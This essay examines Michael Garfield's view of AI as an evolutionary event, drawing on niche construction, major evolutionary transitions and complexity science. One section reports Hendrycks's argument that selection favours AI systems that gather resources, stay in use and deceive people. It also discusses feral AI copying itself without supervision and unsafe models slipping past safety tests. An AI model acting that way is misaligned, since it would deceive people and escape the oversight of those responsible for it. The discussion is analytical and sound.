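# Michael Garfield on AI as a Product and a Cause of Evolution

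## Garfield's work and the biology behind it

Michael Garfield is a writer, artist and podcast host in Santa Fe, New Mexico, who treats artificial intelligence as a recent event in the history of life. In his view, AI is a product of evolution because evolved humans built it, and also a cause of evolution because it is now part of the environment in which humans continue to change. Garfield draws on evolutionary biology and the study of complex systems, which have many interacting parts and whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from each part alone.

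Garfield studied ecology and evolution, finishing his first degree at the University of Kansas, and worked as a scientific illustrator. He later took up integral theory, a philosophy that tries to fit science, psychology and spiritual traditions into one framework. In a 2023 Santa Fe Institute podcast episode, *Michael Garfield & David Krakauer on Evolution, Information, and Jurassic Park*, he traces his main interest to a paper he read in his last semester, in which Martin Nowak and co-authors modelled how language with syntax could evolve. Garfield thought the same mathematics covered the origin of many-celled organisms and of complex societies, and he wanted to do graduate work on a general theory of evolution that included observers, decision-makers and communicators. In 2005 every adviser he approached told him nobody would let a student take on anything so big.

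He started his own podcast, *Future Fossils*, in 2016. From October 2019 until 2023 he produced and hosted *Complexity* for the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre for complex systems. Garfield writes in *Writing & Speaking* that he spent four and a half years there presenting the work of more than 200 researchers to the public. He then joined a spin-out of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that planned to build open-source AI. There he studied what Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and three other celebrated research groups had in common in their best years, and the company also asked him how wisdom can keep pace with power. It soon turned to more urgent work, and he left to pursue the question himself. Garfield tells this story in *Introducing Humans On The Loop*, the 2024 essay that launched his current project with grants from O'Shaughnessy Ventures and the Cosmos Institute.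 The name refers to automated systems that act on their own while a person supervises and can intervene.

*Future Fossils* took the new name, and the podcast now accompanies essays, talks and online discussions. In 2026 it ran *Continual Learning*, a series on AI and intelligence research that Garfield hosted with the cognitive scientist Adam Safron, with support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Guests do much of the talking in these episodes, so readers need to distinguish their views from Garfield's. For example, the notes for a May 2026 episode, on the show page of Garfield's *Humans On The Loop*, explain "value capture", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for what happens when an institution's metrics come to define what people care about. Garfield then says he is going beyond Nguyen's book, and asks whether language models, which can restate anything for a particular reader,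 might weaken the influence of those metrics.

### How Garfield argues

Garfield argues mostly by analogy. The launch essay compares a society's stock of old ideas to a genome. Chickens keep dormant genetic material for making teeth, and he suggests that abandoned customs and heresies may likewise persist unused until conditions suit them again. In The New Modality's *Michael Garfield, paleontologist-futurist*, a profile in his own words, he compares the spread of blockchain projects to the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal body plans roughly 540 million years ago.

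He also likes to change the viewpoint from which a question is asked. The launch essay takes up the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's remark that the purpose of a system is what it does, and replaces "who are we?" with "what do we do?" It then describes a person at different scales, as a city of cells, the author of some choices, or a single cell in a planet-sized computation, depending on where an observer draws the boundary.

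Garfield names exaptation, an idea from biology, as one of his most basic. The word is Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba's term for a trait that arose in one setting and gained a new use in another. Feathers, for example, kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. Garfield applies the idea to inventions, arguing that a tool's maker cannot foresee everything others will do with it and so cannot settle its purpose in advance.

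An analogy can suggest where to look, but finding out how far the likeness goes takes more work. One of Garfield's own interviews, replayed in the Santa Fe Institute episode, gives an example. Doyne Farmer, who studies markets as complex systems, described a model in which trading strategies stand in for species. Farmer and his co-authors computed how a rise in one strategy's wealth changed the profits of the others, and used this to work out which strategies fed on which. In the typical case, traders who bought and sold more or less at random were at the bottom of the food chain, with value investors a level above and trend followers above them. They were surprised to find that at equilibrium every strategy did better when the others grew richer. Garfield's comparisons contain few quantities or forecasts, so they seldom allow a calculation that could surprise him. The fairest test is therefore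 whether the biology has the feature he borrows.

He might not mind this much, since he has defended pluralism for years and told Krakauer in 2023 that no single system would make sense of the world. But the profile in The New Modality, written when *Complexity* was new, describes fourteen years "on the trail of a new unifying theory to explain major evolutionary transitions". Asked there for his biggest dream of a better world, he wishes for one rigorous worldview that would convince scientists and also satisfy artists and religions. These two ambitions are hard to reconcile, and both still appear in his writing about AI.

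### The beaver's dam

In the launch essay, Garfield says that people are, for the most part, "living in the world other choices made already". Biologists have a developed version of this idea called niche construction, the process by which organisms change their surroundings and so change the selection acting on themselves and others. The essay does not use the term, so the connection is an interpretation of Garfield.

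The standard example is the beaver. When a beaver dams a creek, it turns running water into a pond, which changes how nutrients circulate, which other species can live there, and which traits help beavers survive and reproduce. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, point to effects on traits ranging from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease, and those traits may be unrelated to the genes behind dam building.

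The dam can also outlast the animals that built it. Young beavers then grow up beside a pond they did not make and face its selection pressures. Biologists call the altered surroundings that one generation leaves to the next an ecological inheritance. In mathematical models of this inheritance, a population can respond late to a change and can keep evolving in the old direction after the original pressure has gone. These effects, which are easy to miss if one thinks only of genes, arise because a resource may take generations to build up or run down.

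The definition is very wide, since everything an organism does changes something, so Laland and colleagues set out tests. To count as niche construction, an organism must change its environment significantly, and the change must affect selection on some population, perhaps its own. To show that evolution followed, researchers must also find a population that changed in response, which nobody has yet done for many nests and burrows. Dairy farming meets all these tests, because gene variants that let adults digest milk sugar spread through the populations that took it up.

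The geneticist Richard Lewontin had put the underlying idea into two equations in 1983. Write O for the state of the organisms and E for the state of their environment. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, give the pair as:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The left side of each equation is a rate of change over time, and f and g are functions that determine that rate from the current state of the organisms and their environment. In the upper equation, the evolution of organisms depends on their current traits and their environment. In the lower one, the environment's change depends on its current state and the organisms in it.

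Lewontin criticized a model in which the lower equation is dE/dt = g(E), so the environment changes independently of the organisms, as a climate would if nothing alive affected it. In that model, one could calculate the whole history of E first and then work out how the organisms respond. Adding O to the lower equation means the two histories have to be solved together, because each change in the beavers alters the pond and each change in the pond alters the selection on later beavers.

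The equations leave f and g unspecified, so they don't determine how fast such a loop runs or whether it settles down, oscillates or runs away. Shen and Feldman report that Lewontin thought modern biology could not have progressed without treating the environment separately, as the older model did, though he considered the separation bad biology for the problems that remained.

In 1982, Richard Dawkins gave a different account of the dam, calling it part of the beaver's extended phenotype, meaning the effects of its genes that reach beyond its body. On this account, a dam evolves much as a tail does. Laland and Sterelny (2006) describe the usual model, in which genes for dam building spread because beavers carrying them reproduced more than beavers carrying rival genes. The feedback in this model runs from the dam to the genes that produced it. Niche construction also includes the pond's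 effects on the beaver's other genes and on beavers born long after the builders died.

Niche construction also covers changes that no specific gene produces, whereas an extended phenotype must be an adaptation with a genetic basis. Dairy farming, for example, is a learned practice, yet it changed human genes. In the Negev desert, snails that eat lichens growing inside rocks produce soil as a by-product, and the soil supports a whole ecosystem. Applying this biology to technology requires the wider concept, because there is no specific gene for building data centres.

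### Is niche construction an evolutionary process?

Biologists agree that beavers change their environment, but disagree over whether such niche construction is an evolutionary process in its own right or just one of the circumstances that set natural selection to work. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) presents both sides, with Kevin Laland defending the first view and four sceptics opposing it.

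The sceptics define evolution as change in the frequency of DNA sequences in a population. Mutation and migration supply the variation, while natural selection and random drift sort it. The sceptics argue that building a dam does none of this and resembles a shift in the climate, which may cause selection but is not itself selection. Laland answers that organisms, unlike a climate, act on information they have inherited or learned. They push environments into states that would not otherwise occur, and so bias selection in consistent directions. He thinks an account that treats this as background leaves out part of the cause.

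Both sides tell the dairy story, in different styles, and agree on nearly every fact in it. Laland points out that some biologists once wrongly believed the milk-digesting variants spread before farming did, and that researchers sympathetic to his approach helped to correct them. The sceptics reply that standard theory easily accommodates the corrected order. Both sides accept that biologists can use standard theory to study any case of niche construction, and that they were studying such cases long before the name existed. Here they disagree largely about what to call a process and where to direct attention.

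A more substantial question is whether organisms tend to make their environments suit them. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* describes lizards that improve their fit with cold places by seeking out warm spots, and so partly escape selection for a hardier physiology. Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, deny that this amounts to a second route to adaptation. They object that Lewontin was attacking a misdescription of standard theory, since Darwin himself wrote a book about earthworms living in soil that earthworms had made. They also argue that Lewontin's symmetrical equations hide a difference, because only the upper one contains natural selection, which accumulates improvements, while the lower one contains mere cause and effect.

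Their thought experiment uses beavers again. Suppose beavers in a land without lakes happen to evolve flat tails and webbed feet, then start building dams on a whim. The new ponds make those tails and feet useful, but only by coincidence. If selection had favoured the dam builders, the fit would not be a coincidence, but ordinary natural selection would explain it.

This objection matters more for Garfield than the argument over labels. His argument depends on feedback between organisms and their surroundings, which everyone accepts. But the biology does not guarantee that organisms will benefit from the surroundings they construct. Laland holds that they usually benefit in the short term, though he grants that effects can build up over generations and reverse the benefit. In the sceptics' example, parasites competing inside a host can use it up so fast that they kill it sooner.

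Theorists are still extending the idea. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, from October 2026, models things that never reproduce. In one baseline run without niche construction, type B units last twenty time steps and type A units last ten, and B comes to dominate just by lasting longer. If this work holds up, it would make the biology easier to apply to machines, which do not have offspring in the ordinary sense.

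### Major evolutionary transitions

The launch essay also describes the present as one of the transitions that interrupt long stable periods in the history of the biosphere. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave biologists this concept, the major evolutionary transition, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger individual, or inherited information is stored and passed on in a new way.

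The origin of the complex cell, the kind that makes up animals, plants and fungi, illustrates the first half of that definition. About two billion years ago, two lineages of simpler cells became one when a bacterium came to live permanently inside a host cell. *Asgard archaea*, a review from March 2026, traces the likely host to a group of single-celled microbes that biologists discovered about ten years ago. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (2026) explains that the bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which convert energy for the cell, and that the last common ancestor of all complex cells probably already had them.

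Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, state that once such a transition is complete, the parts can replicate only within the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each part. Unrelated partners can come together, as in the complex cell, or identical units can stay together after dividing, as in the first many-celled bodies. Many associations stop partway. The microbes in a biofilm, a film of cells living on a surface, separate and regroup instead of staying together across generations, so each keeps its own evolutionary interests and conflict can block closer union.

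Such events may also depend on the kind of feedback Lewontin described. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that the complex cell appeared when it did because the Earth's surface, which had been changing together with life, had become habitable for it, and that it did not have to wait for a very unlikely accident. They are also wary of describing evolution as an ascent towards more advanced forms, which any talk of "stages" risks doing.

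Many biologists now keep only the half of the definition that concerns new individuals. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* (2024) notes that this narrower definition excludes sex and language, because neither created a new unit of selection. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) makes the same distinction, which affects whether AI counts as a major transition. A new way of storing and transmitting information would satisfy the wider definition, but the narrower one would require people and machines to become a single thing that reproduces and evolves as a whole.

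## AI as a stage in the evolution of life

For at least ten years, Garfield has presented AI as an evolutionary event, though his account of what is evolving has shifted. In *How to Live in the Future*, a talk at Portugal's Boom Festival in August 2016, he said that people and machines were growing more compatible "in the same way that we domesticated corn and corn domesticated us". He argued that humans are themselves something that Earth's geology does, and that they should treat AI as a baby to bring up well. He objected to the common picture of AI as a demon emerging from the machine.

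The same talk makes a much larger claim when it describes the internet swallowing people until they "awaken together into this planetary identity". Such an identity would require a single larger individual with people and machines as its parts, and coevolution doesn't necessarily produce one. Maize and people, for example, have coevolved, each altering the selection acting on the other. Maize can no longer scatter its own seed, so it needs farmers, and many societies arranged their working year around it. Yet after some nine thousand years, maize and people still reproduce separately.

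By 2019 Garfield was describing a change in how people understand themselves. In an interview with FutureTech Podcast, he said that cells, animals, societies, ecosystems and the whole planet are "different frames of this single metabolic process", and that people were coming to see themselves as embedded in it. He thought people who talked of a future merger with machines ignored how close humans already were to their devices, which they carry all day and sleep beside. But if the planet has always been one process, computers did not make it one. The transition he describes in this interview is conceptual, and could happen without any change in what reproduces or what selection acts on.

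Garfield also makes the stronger claim in biologists' terms. According to his profile in The New Modality, the major transitions he hoped to explain include "the one we're all participating in". The 2024 launch essay calls what is happening an "efflorescence of diverse intelligences".

Garfield had used the word "efflorescence" before, for the Cambrian explosion, in *The Evolution of Surveillance*, a group of essays written between 2013 and 2020. Those essays follow the zoologist Andrew Parker, who proposed that the first eyes set off the explosion. Once predators could see prey from a distance, prey did better with eyes, armour or speed, and every improvement on one side made life harder for the other. Garfield was an early tester of Google Glass, a headset with a camera and a small display, and he thought of it as a new sense that might have similar effects. Parker's theory is one of several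 explanations for the Cambrian explosion, and Garfield calls it a "modern myth" that gives people a way to see their own situation.

The Cambrian explosion is not on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major transitions. The animals involved were already multicellular individuals, and they diversified into new kinds. A sudden variety of chatbots, recommendation systems and robots resembles that diversification more than it resembles the origin of the complex cell. Much of what Garfield says about the present would still hold if he called it a diversification, but he would have to give up the suggestion that people and machines are joining into a larger whole.

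His more recent work is more about coevolution. The stated subject of Garfield's publication is "human-technology co-evolution". In July 2025 he called an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, which asks whether humans are destined to become crabs, probably his "most comprehensive and audacious statement" on the subject. Aeon's summary compares technology to a hard exoskeleton that has formed around people. That October he recorded *Co-Evolving with Magical Technologies* (2025) with Sam Arbesman, scientist-in-residence at the investment firm Lux Capital. The episode notes list "the co-domestication of software bugs and people" among the topics but don't attribute the idea to either speaker.

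Garfield's argument describes a pattern of niche construction, though he doesn't usually use that phrase. The pattern is clearest in a line from the surveillance essays: "Complex environments require more complex participants". He adds that those participants then make the environment more complex still.

### A feedback loop in language

The clearest present-day example of this pattern is in the words people use. Developers train a language model on text that people wrote, and the model learns which words tend to follow which. They then train it further on people's judgements of its answers, after which it uses some words more often than the original writers did. When people ask the model to draft and polish their prose, some of these words appear under their names, and others enter their own vocabulary. The words become more common in English, both in print and in recordings. Children learn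 the language from this English, and developers collect text from it to train later models.

Lewontin's two equations fit this loop if O stands for the habits of speakers and models and E stands for the stock of language, which outlasts its contributors as a beaver's pond outlasts the beavers that built it. This is an interpretation of Garfield. He comes closest to it when he describes people as having "minds trained on a culture that flows faster than our flesh".

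Hiromu Yakura, Ezequiel Lopez-Lopez, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) measured the middle of the loop, AI's influence on people, in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. They studied speech because a rise in ChatGPT's typical words in writing might only show that people were pasting in its text. To identify words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do, they compared human writing with ChatGPT's versions of it. They transcribed about 280,000 talks and presentations from more than 20,000 YouTube channels belonging to academic institutions. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, speakers used words such as "delve", "realm", "meticulous" and "adept" up to 51% more often than in the three years before.

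Many academic talks are scripted, so some of these speakers may have been reading sentences that ChatGPT wrote. A later version of the study therefore adds 771,591 podcast episodes, where speech is mostly unscripted, and finds an abrupt rise there too. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek (2025) looked only at unscripted speech, using 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent trend. The paper leaves open whether chatbots caused the rise, since words also come into fashion on their own and models may have amplified an existing trend.

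Both studies give good evidence that a population's vocabulary moved toward the models' vocabulary, within months and on a large scale. Neither study follows individual speakers to see whether the heaviest chatbot users changed the most, or measures how much the altered speech shapes later models.

This is cultural change, because people picked up the words from what they read and heard. It would be genetic evolution only if the new linguistic surroundings led people with certain gene variants to have more children, making those variants more common. No one has shown anything like that, and using a word like "delve" has no obvious effect on how many children someone has. There has also hardly been time, since ChatGPT is four years old and a human generation takes more than twenty-five. Dairy farming did change human genes, but over thousands of years and through a food that affected who survived.

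In an interview with OSV, the company of his funder Jim O'Shaughnessy, Garfield said that selection works on genes, organisms and populations at once, "moving at different frequencies". That is a reasonable description of the biology, but it makes it easy to mistake evidence of a fast process for evidence of a slow one. Evidence that AI is changing culture quickly does not show that it is changing human bodies or that a new kind of organism is coming.

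### What a human–AI individual would need

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that people and AI may come to depend on each other so heavily that they function as one individual, with selection acting on the combination. They present this as a speculative possibility that deserves attention alongside more immediate worries about safety.

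Selection can act on combinations only if they vary, reproduce, and pass on their differences. Suppose every child received a copy of its parents' AI assistant, including what the assistant had learned from them. Families would then differ in their assistants as well as their genes, and children would inherit both together. If some pairings of person and assistant led to more surviving children, those pairings would spread. After enough generations, it might make sense to treat the pair as the unit that was evolving.

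Present arrangements are nothing like this. One company serves the same model to millions of unrelated people and can replace it for all of them on the same day, while two sisters may use rival products. An assistant's stored memories do vary somewhat from user to user, but people don't normally leave those memories to their children. Heavy dependence on AI could therefore grow for decades without producing a new evolutionary individual, because dependence alone does not cause differences between people to be inherited together with differences between their AIs.

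Another difficulty with the comparison to the complex cell is that language models have no history of reproducing independently, as the lineages of the host and the bacterium each had for a very long time. People built language models, largely from what other people had written, and companies decide when to copy them, so in this respect they are more like the beaver's dam than the bacterium.

The interests of humans and AI models are also less closely tied than those of a cell and its mitochondria. Mitochondria pass from mother to child inside the egg, so a mitochondrion that badly damages its host usually reduces its own chance of being passed on. A model spreads when it attracts customers or investment, so a companion chatbot could become very popular even if its users had fewer children than other people.

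The parts also lose a great deal when they join a larger individual. Human mitochondria cannot survive outside the cell and retain only 37 genes, while their free-living ancestor probably had more than a thousand. Most cells in an animal's body have no chance of founding a line of their own and instead support the few that become eggs or sperm. Garfield acknowledges this loss in the surveillance essays, where he writes that an emerging individual "exerts a pressure of simplification" on its members, though he also expects a large and stable whole to have room for many specialists. He thinks one lineage might be shaped into "both smarter and dumber forms of itself" and asks how rare each outcome would be, but leaves the question open.

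Years after Garfield began wearing Google Glass, he took it out of its box and found that Google had withdrawn the app that connected it to his phone. The device had appeared in his dreams and on his business card, and he compares the loss to a phantom limb. His story vividly describes what it is like to rely on something that a company can switch off. But he depended on the headset less than a mitochondrion depends on its cell, because he could live without it. The biological test is whether people could still survive and have children without AI, and at present they could.

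The case for AI as a major transition is stronger under the wider definition. Language models store a huge amount of human culture in numerical form and can produce new text from it on request, which is arguably a new way of keeping and passing on information. Such a transition would be comparable to writing or printing, and people would remain separate organisms. Garfield's statements are easier to defend under this definition, though he doesn't say which one he intends.

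### Selection among AI systems

AI systems might also evolve as a population of their own. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, draws much darker conclusions from that prospect in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs wherever things vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others, so it does not require DNA. AI systems already differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and the most useful get copied and imitated.

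Hendrycks then argues that companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AI may overtake competitors that hold back. AI systems that are good at gaining resources, staying in use and, where it helps, deceiving people would tend to outlast others. He calls such systems selfish, meaning that they promote their own spread at others' expense, whatever they feel, if anything. Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that its usual causes would protect humans. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to people. Animals also help partners who can return the favour, but people may eventually have little to offer AI systems.

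In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but argue that it is closer to domestication, because people do the selecting. Dogs' ancestors, unlike wolves', reproduced because people liked them. Developers and customers likewise choose AI systems with some foresight, and they can choose docile and obedient ones. Fierce competition between companies therefore need not favour selfish machines, just as competition between dog breeders need not favour dogs that bite. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

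This reply seems right about the direction developers are trying to push, but breeders don't always get what they want. They bred pugs for flat faces and produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A more worrying example is barnyard grass, a weed that rice farmers pulled up by hand for centuries wherever they recognised it. By doing so, they unintentionally selected for a form that looks very much like rice. Developers who discard every model that fails a safety test will likewise keep the safe models and any unsafe ones that pass. How serious this is depends on how well the tests distinguish between them.

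The distinction between breeding and evolving would also become less clear if AI systems did more of the work of producing their successors. Szathmáry, whose account of the major transitions Garfield's language recalls, recently co-authored a paper on AI that can itself evolve. Such systems could copy themselves and vary without human intervention, which would remove one of the main differences between a language model and a living lineage. Hendrycks's argument would then apply much more strongly, and so would the feral case that Boudry and Friederich concede.

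Garfield's picture of people and corn describes domestication, so it is closest to Boudry and Friederich's view. In the notes to a March 2026 episode, he calls humans "our self-domesticated species". But Boudry and Friederich rely on human breeders who can stand back and choose, while Garfield thinks the breeders are under pressure too. He told OSV that it is ridiculous to try to change Elon Musk's mind, because Musk "exists within an incentive landscape" and is as constrained as anyone else. If that is true of the people who run AI companies, then the market is partly selecting the breeders, and Garfield has reached one of Hendrycks's main premises through a different argument.

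In the same interview, he places human–technology coevolution within a history of symbiosis and predator–prey arms races going back at least half a billion years. Coevolution can produce either outcome, and the two would mean very different futures for people living with AI. Garfield does not say what would lead to one rather than the other. Judging from biology, the outcome may depend partly on whether AI systems can copy themselves without permission and whether they do better when their users do better. His 2016 advice to raise AI well assumes that people will continue to decide which systems get copied, which his account of coevolution does not guarantee.

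## Intelligence spread across people, machines and institutions

If nobody fully controls how people and machines change each other, it is unclear what personal autonomy could mean. In 2024 the Cosmos Institute held an essay contest on how to develop or govern AI so as to protect human autonomy. In his entry, *Refactoring “Autonomy” & “Freedom” for The Age of Language Models*, Garfield disputes the question itself. He starts with a dictionary's two definitions of autonomy, self-government and independence from outside control, and objects that both assume a clear boundary between a self and everything outside it.

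Garfield denies that there is a separate self, repeating the launch essay's point that where a person begins and ends depends on the scale of the description. He thinks the idea suited eighteenth-century Europe, where people read print alone and news travelled only as fast as a letter. Today a shopper's purchase affects supply chains across the world, and the shopper can rarely find out what those effects were. He therefore defines freedom as the capacity to choose "within a known space of parameters", and deliberately leaves independence out of the definition.

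On this definition, people become freer when they understand and can affect what they depend on. Someone who cannot vote or build has no influence on infrastructure, he writes, and someone who cannot learn votes blindly. Both abilities need schools, public records and institutions that work, so he concludes that fostering a person's autonomy requires attending to the health of the systems around them.

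That much is reasonable, but depending on someone is different from being under their control. A patient who depends on a surgeon still has autonomy if she can refuse the operation. The contest was largely about control, since the people who run AI systems may be able to steer what others think and do. Showing that selves are porous doesn't answer this worry, and arguably makes it more pressing, because a porous self is easier to steer.

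Garfield ends the essay with a reply to the writer Christina Fedor, comparing a person who seeks escape from all ties to a cell that ignores the body's commands. The alternative to serving the larger self, he writes, is "to become malignant". The comparison calls for caution because nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg, so a skin cell that dies for the body still helps its own genes. Citizens have no such shared genetic interest, and anyone who claims to speak for the whole could use the comparison to call a dissenter a disease.

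### Four principles from complexity science

Garfield then lists principles for designing and governing technology. One is to balance lasting memory against forgetting. Garfield writes that networks whose members have long memories adapt slowly to change, while networks with short memories cannot hold a stable picture of their surroundings. He gives no model, but a running average shows the trade-off. Suppose a system tracks some quantity by moving its estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards each day's observation:

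new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × observation

With *a* = 0.5, the system closes half the gap in one day after a sudden change, but random errors in the observations make the estimate fluctuate, with a variance one third that of a single observation. With *a* = 0.1, the variance falls to one nineteenth, but closing half the gap takes about a week. No value of *a* is best everywhere, which is why Garfield wants a mixture. He suggests durable archives of languages and customs for rare emergencies, and elsewhere systems that overwrite old data, as security cameras do. Current language models are much closer to the durable kind. In the notes to an October 2026 episode, Garfield describes them as "a kind of static crystal of compressed intelligence", because they are trained on the whole web and then stop changing.

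He also wants people to stay partly illegible to the systems that govern them. Legibility, an idea popularized by the anthropologist James Scott, is the degree to which a state, market or machine can measure and classify what it governs. Once an institution rewards a measure, people work to improve that measure and neglect whatever it omits. Garfield's examples are teachers who prepare pupils for standardized tests instead of teaching them to think, and Bell Labs, where he says managers ruined a record of invention by demanding ever earlier returns on research.

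This principle needs a limit, since a government that knows nothing about incomes cannot pay benefits to the poor. Garfield complains in the same essay that companies hide the data that would show their share of carbon emissions. He seems to want institutions to know less about people and people to know more about institutions, which is a better rule than illegibility for everyone. That rule would also restore some of the independence he removed from his definition, because people are freer from a state that knows less about them.

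A related principle is to match the scale of data collection to the problem. A city deciding how many buses to run needs passenger counts by route and hour, but not passengers' identities. Garfield hopes AI can act as a telescope or microscope that reveals where to intervene, without anyone using it to micromanage behaviour. His technical example is reservoir computing, a method for forecasting chaotic systems such as the weather. A reservoir computer feeds data into a fixed network full of feedback connections, and engineers train only the final layer, which reads the network's state. Adding noise during training can keep the forecasts stable, but the system still needs the data, so Garfield isn't quite right that it forecasts further ahead by injecting noise instead of gathering more data. The example does support the smaller point that fitting every detail of the past can make a forecast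 worse.

The remaining principle is to preserve many kinds of intelligence. Garfield argues that human autonomy depends on this, because humans could only arise, and can only persist, amid an enormous variety of nonhuman cognition. He describes that variety with two scales, one borrowed from David Krakauer and the other from the complexity scientist Ricard Solé.

### Krakauer's measure of individuality

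How could visitors to an unfamiliar planet pick out its living individuals without knowing what to look for? Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, suggest looking for collections of parts whose present state carries information about their own future. They use mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Write S for a system's state now, E for the state of its environment, and S′ for the system's next state. What S and E together reveal about S′ can then be divided in two ways:

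I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)

I(S, E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E)

The vertical bar means "given". The upper line attributes to the system everything its own state predicts, then adds whatever the environment contributes beyond that. The lower line reverses the order, starting with the environment.

Suppose a switch starts on or off at random, and its environment tosses a coin. If the switch keeps its position, that position supplies the full one bit of information about its next position, and the coin adds nothing. If the switch copies the coin, the environment supplies the whole bit. If the switch flips on heads and stays put on tails, neither its current position nor the coin alone gives any information about its next position, but the two together predict it perfectly.

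A researcher finds where an individual ends by enlarging the candidate system until adding more no longer improves its predictions of itself. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies this idea to groups of species in simulated ecosystems. *The information theory of individuality* (2020), the published version of the theory by Krakauer and his co-authors, distinguishes organismal, colonial and driven individuals, which differ in how much they inherit from their past and how much they depend on their environment.

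Garfield turns this into a single spectrum, from whirlpools, which persist because of the riverbed and the water, to hypothetical organisms determined entirely by inheritance. The theory supports his claims that individuality comes in degrees, that individuals can contain other individuals, and that a society might count as an individual. But the switch that flips on heads has no natural place on his spectrum, because its future depends jointly on its past and its environment.

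The word "autonomy" causes a bigger problem. Krakauer and colleagues use it for the information a system's past gives about its future, and they connect it with relative independence from the environment, the idea Garfield wants to discard. This information is also a poor measure of freedom, since a prisoner with a strict daily routine could score highly.

Another part of the theory would support Garfield better. A system can depend causally on its environment and still be predictable from its own state, if that state already reflects what the environment is about to do. A squirrel depends on the seasons, but someone who had studied its autumn hoard would learn little more about its winter behaviour from the weather. This gives autonomy without independence a fairly precise meaning, in which the squirrel is autonomous to the extent that it anticipates what it depends on. Garfield doesn't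 make this connection, but it fits his claim that freedom requires some understanding of one's dependencies.

### Solid and liquid brains

Solé and his co-authors set out the other scale in *Liquid brains, solid brains* (2019). In a solid brain, the neurons stay in place and learning changes the connections between them. A liquid brain consists of units that move and have no lasting connections, such as the ants in a colony or the cells of the immune system. Ordinary artificial neural networks are solid, because training changes the strength of their connections but not their layout.

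Garfield describes the distinction accurately, but it supports only part of his conclusion. At a Santa Fe Institute workshop, Solé suggested that the flexibility of liquid brains may limit how complex their individual members can be (*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, 2021). If so, different designs probably suit different problems, though *An AI Theory of Mind Will Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers still don't know which problems liquid brains handle better. People certainly need more than one kind, since everyone relies on a solid brain, a liquid immune system and the soil microbes that feed crops. Garfield would need further argument to show that human autonomy depends on termite colonies, or on kinds of machine intelligence that nobody has built.

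Garfield also asks why evolution has left so many possible kinds of intelligence unused. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) try to answer this by placing cells, animals, robots and human–AI pairs on maps of possible cognition. Known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. The researchers attribute the gaps to physical constraints, accidents of evolutionary history and the limits of current engineering, and they expect hybrids of living and artificial parts to fill some of them. The maps are qualitative, so the size of a gap depends partly on which axes the researchers chose.

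Their clearest example of a hybrid is a slime mould in a maze. On an open surface, the mould spreads irregularly towards food. Inside a maze, the walls restrict where it can grow, and its network of tubes settles into short paths between the food sources. The walls contain no information about the best route, and the mould has no internal representation of it. The mould and the maze solve the problem together, which makes this a clear case of intelligence spread across an organism and an artefact.

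### Organisms, machines and markets

In his 2025 essay *What Is "Being More Than A Machine"?*, Garfield questions the categories "life" and "machine". As a student, he refused to defend any of the seven or so main definitions of a species because each fails in some cases. He thinks "life" and "machine" have similar problems, and sides with the biologist Michael Levin, whose laboratory studies cells and tissues as problem-solvers.

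Levin argues in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that calling something a machine is proposing a way of dealing with it. Treating a body as a mechanism works well for an orthopaedic surgeon but would work badly for a psychotherapist. Levin prefers a continuum to a fixed line, and asks anyone who believes in such a line to say where it falls for a being made half of human cells and half of circuitry, or at what moment an embryo's chemistry becomes a mind. *Collective intelligence* (2024) also treats intelligence as a continuum, using William James's definition of it as a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means.

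Garfield combines this with a view he takes from the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell, who group language models with markets and bureaucracies. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) explains that all three compress information. When the price of flour rises, a baker can use less of it without knowing that a harvest failed, because the price compresses a lot of information into one number. Government statistics compress information about a population, and language models compress what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. Compression also loses information. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, paid little attention to housing, and so helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

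These two views fit together less well than Garfield suggests. Levin wants scientists to look for minds in unfamiliar places. Farrell and colleagues think people too readily mistake markets and models for agents, and that this distracts them from asking who owns the models and who profits. Their claim that large models are not agents quickly became outdated, since models now plan work, run code and send one another messages. Their comparison of models to bureaucracies still holds, because bureaucracies act as well as summarise information.

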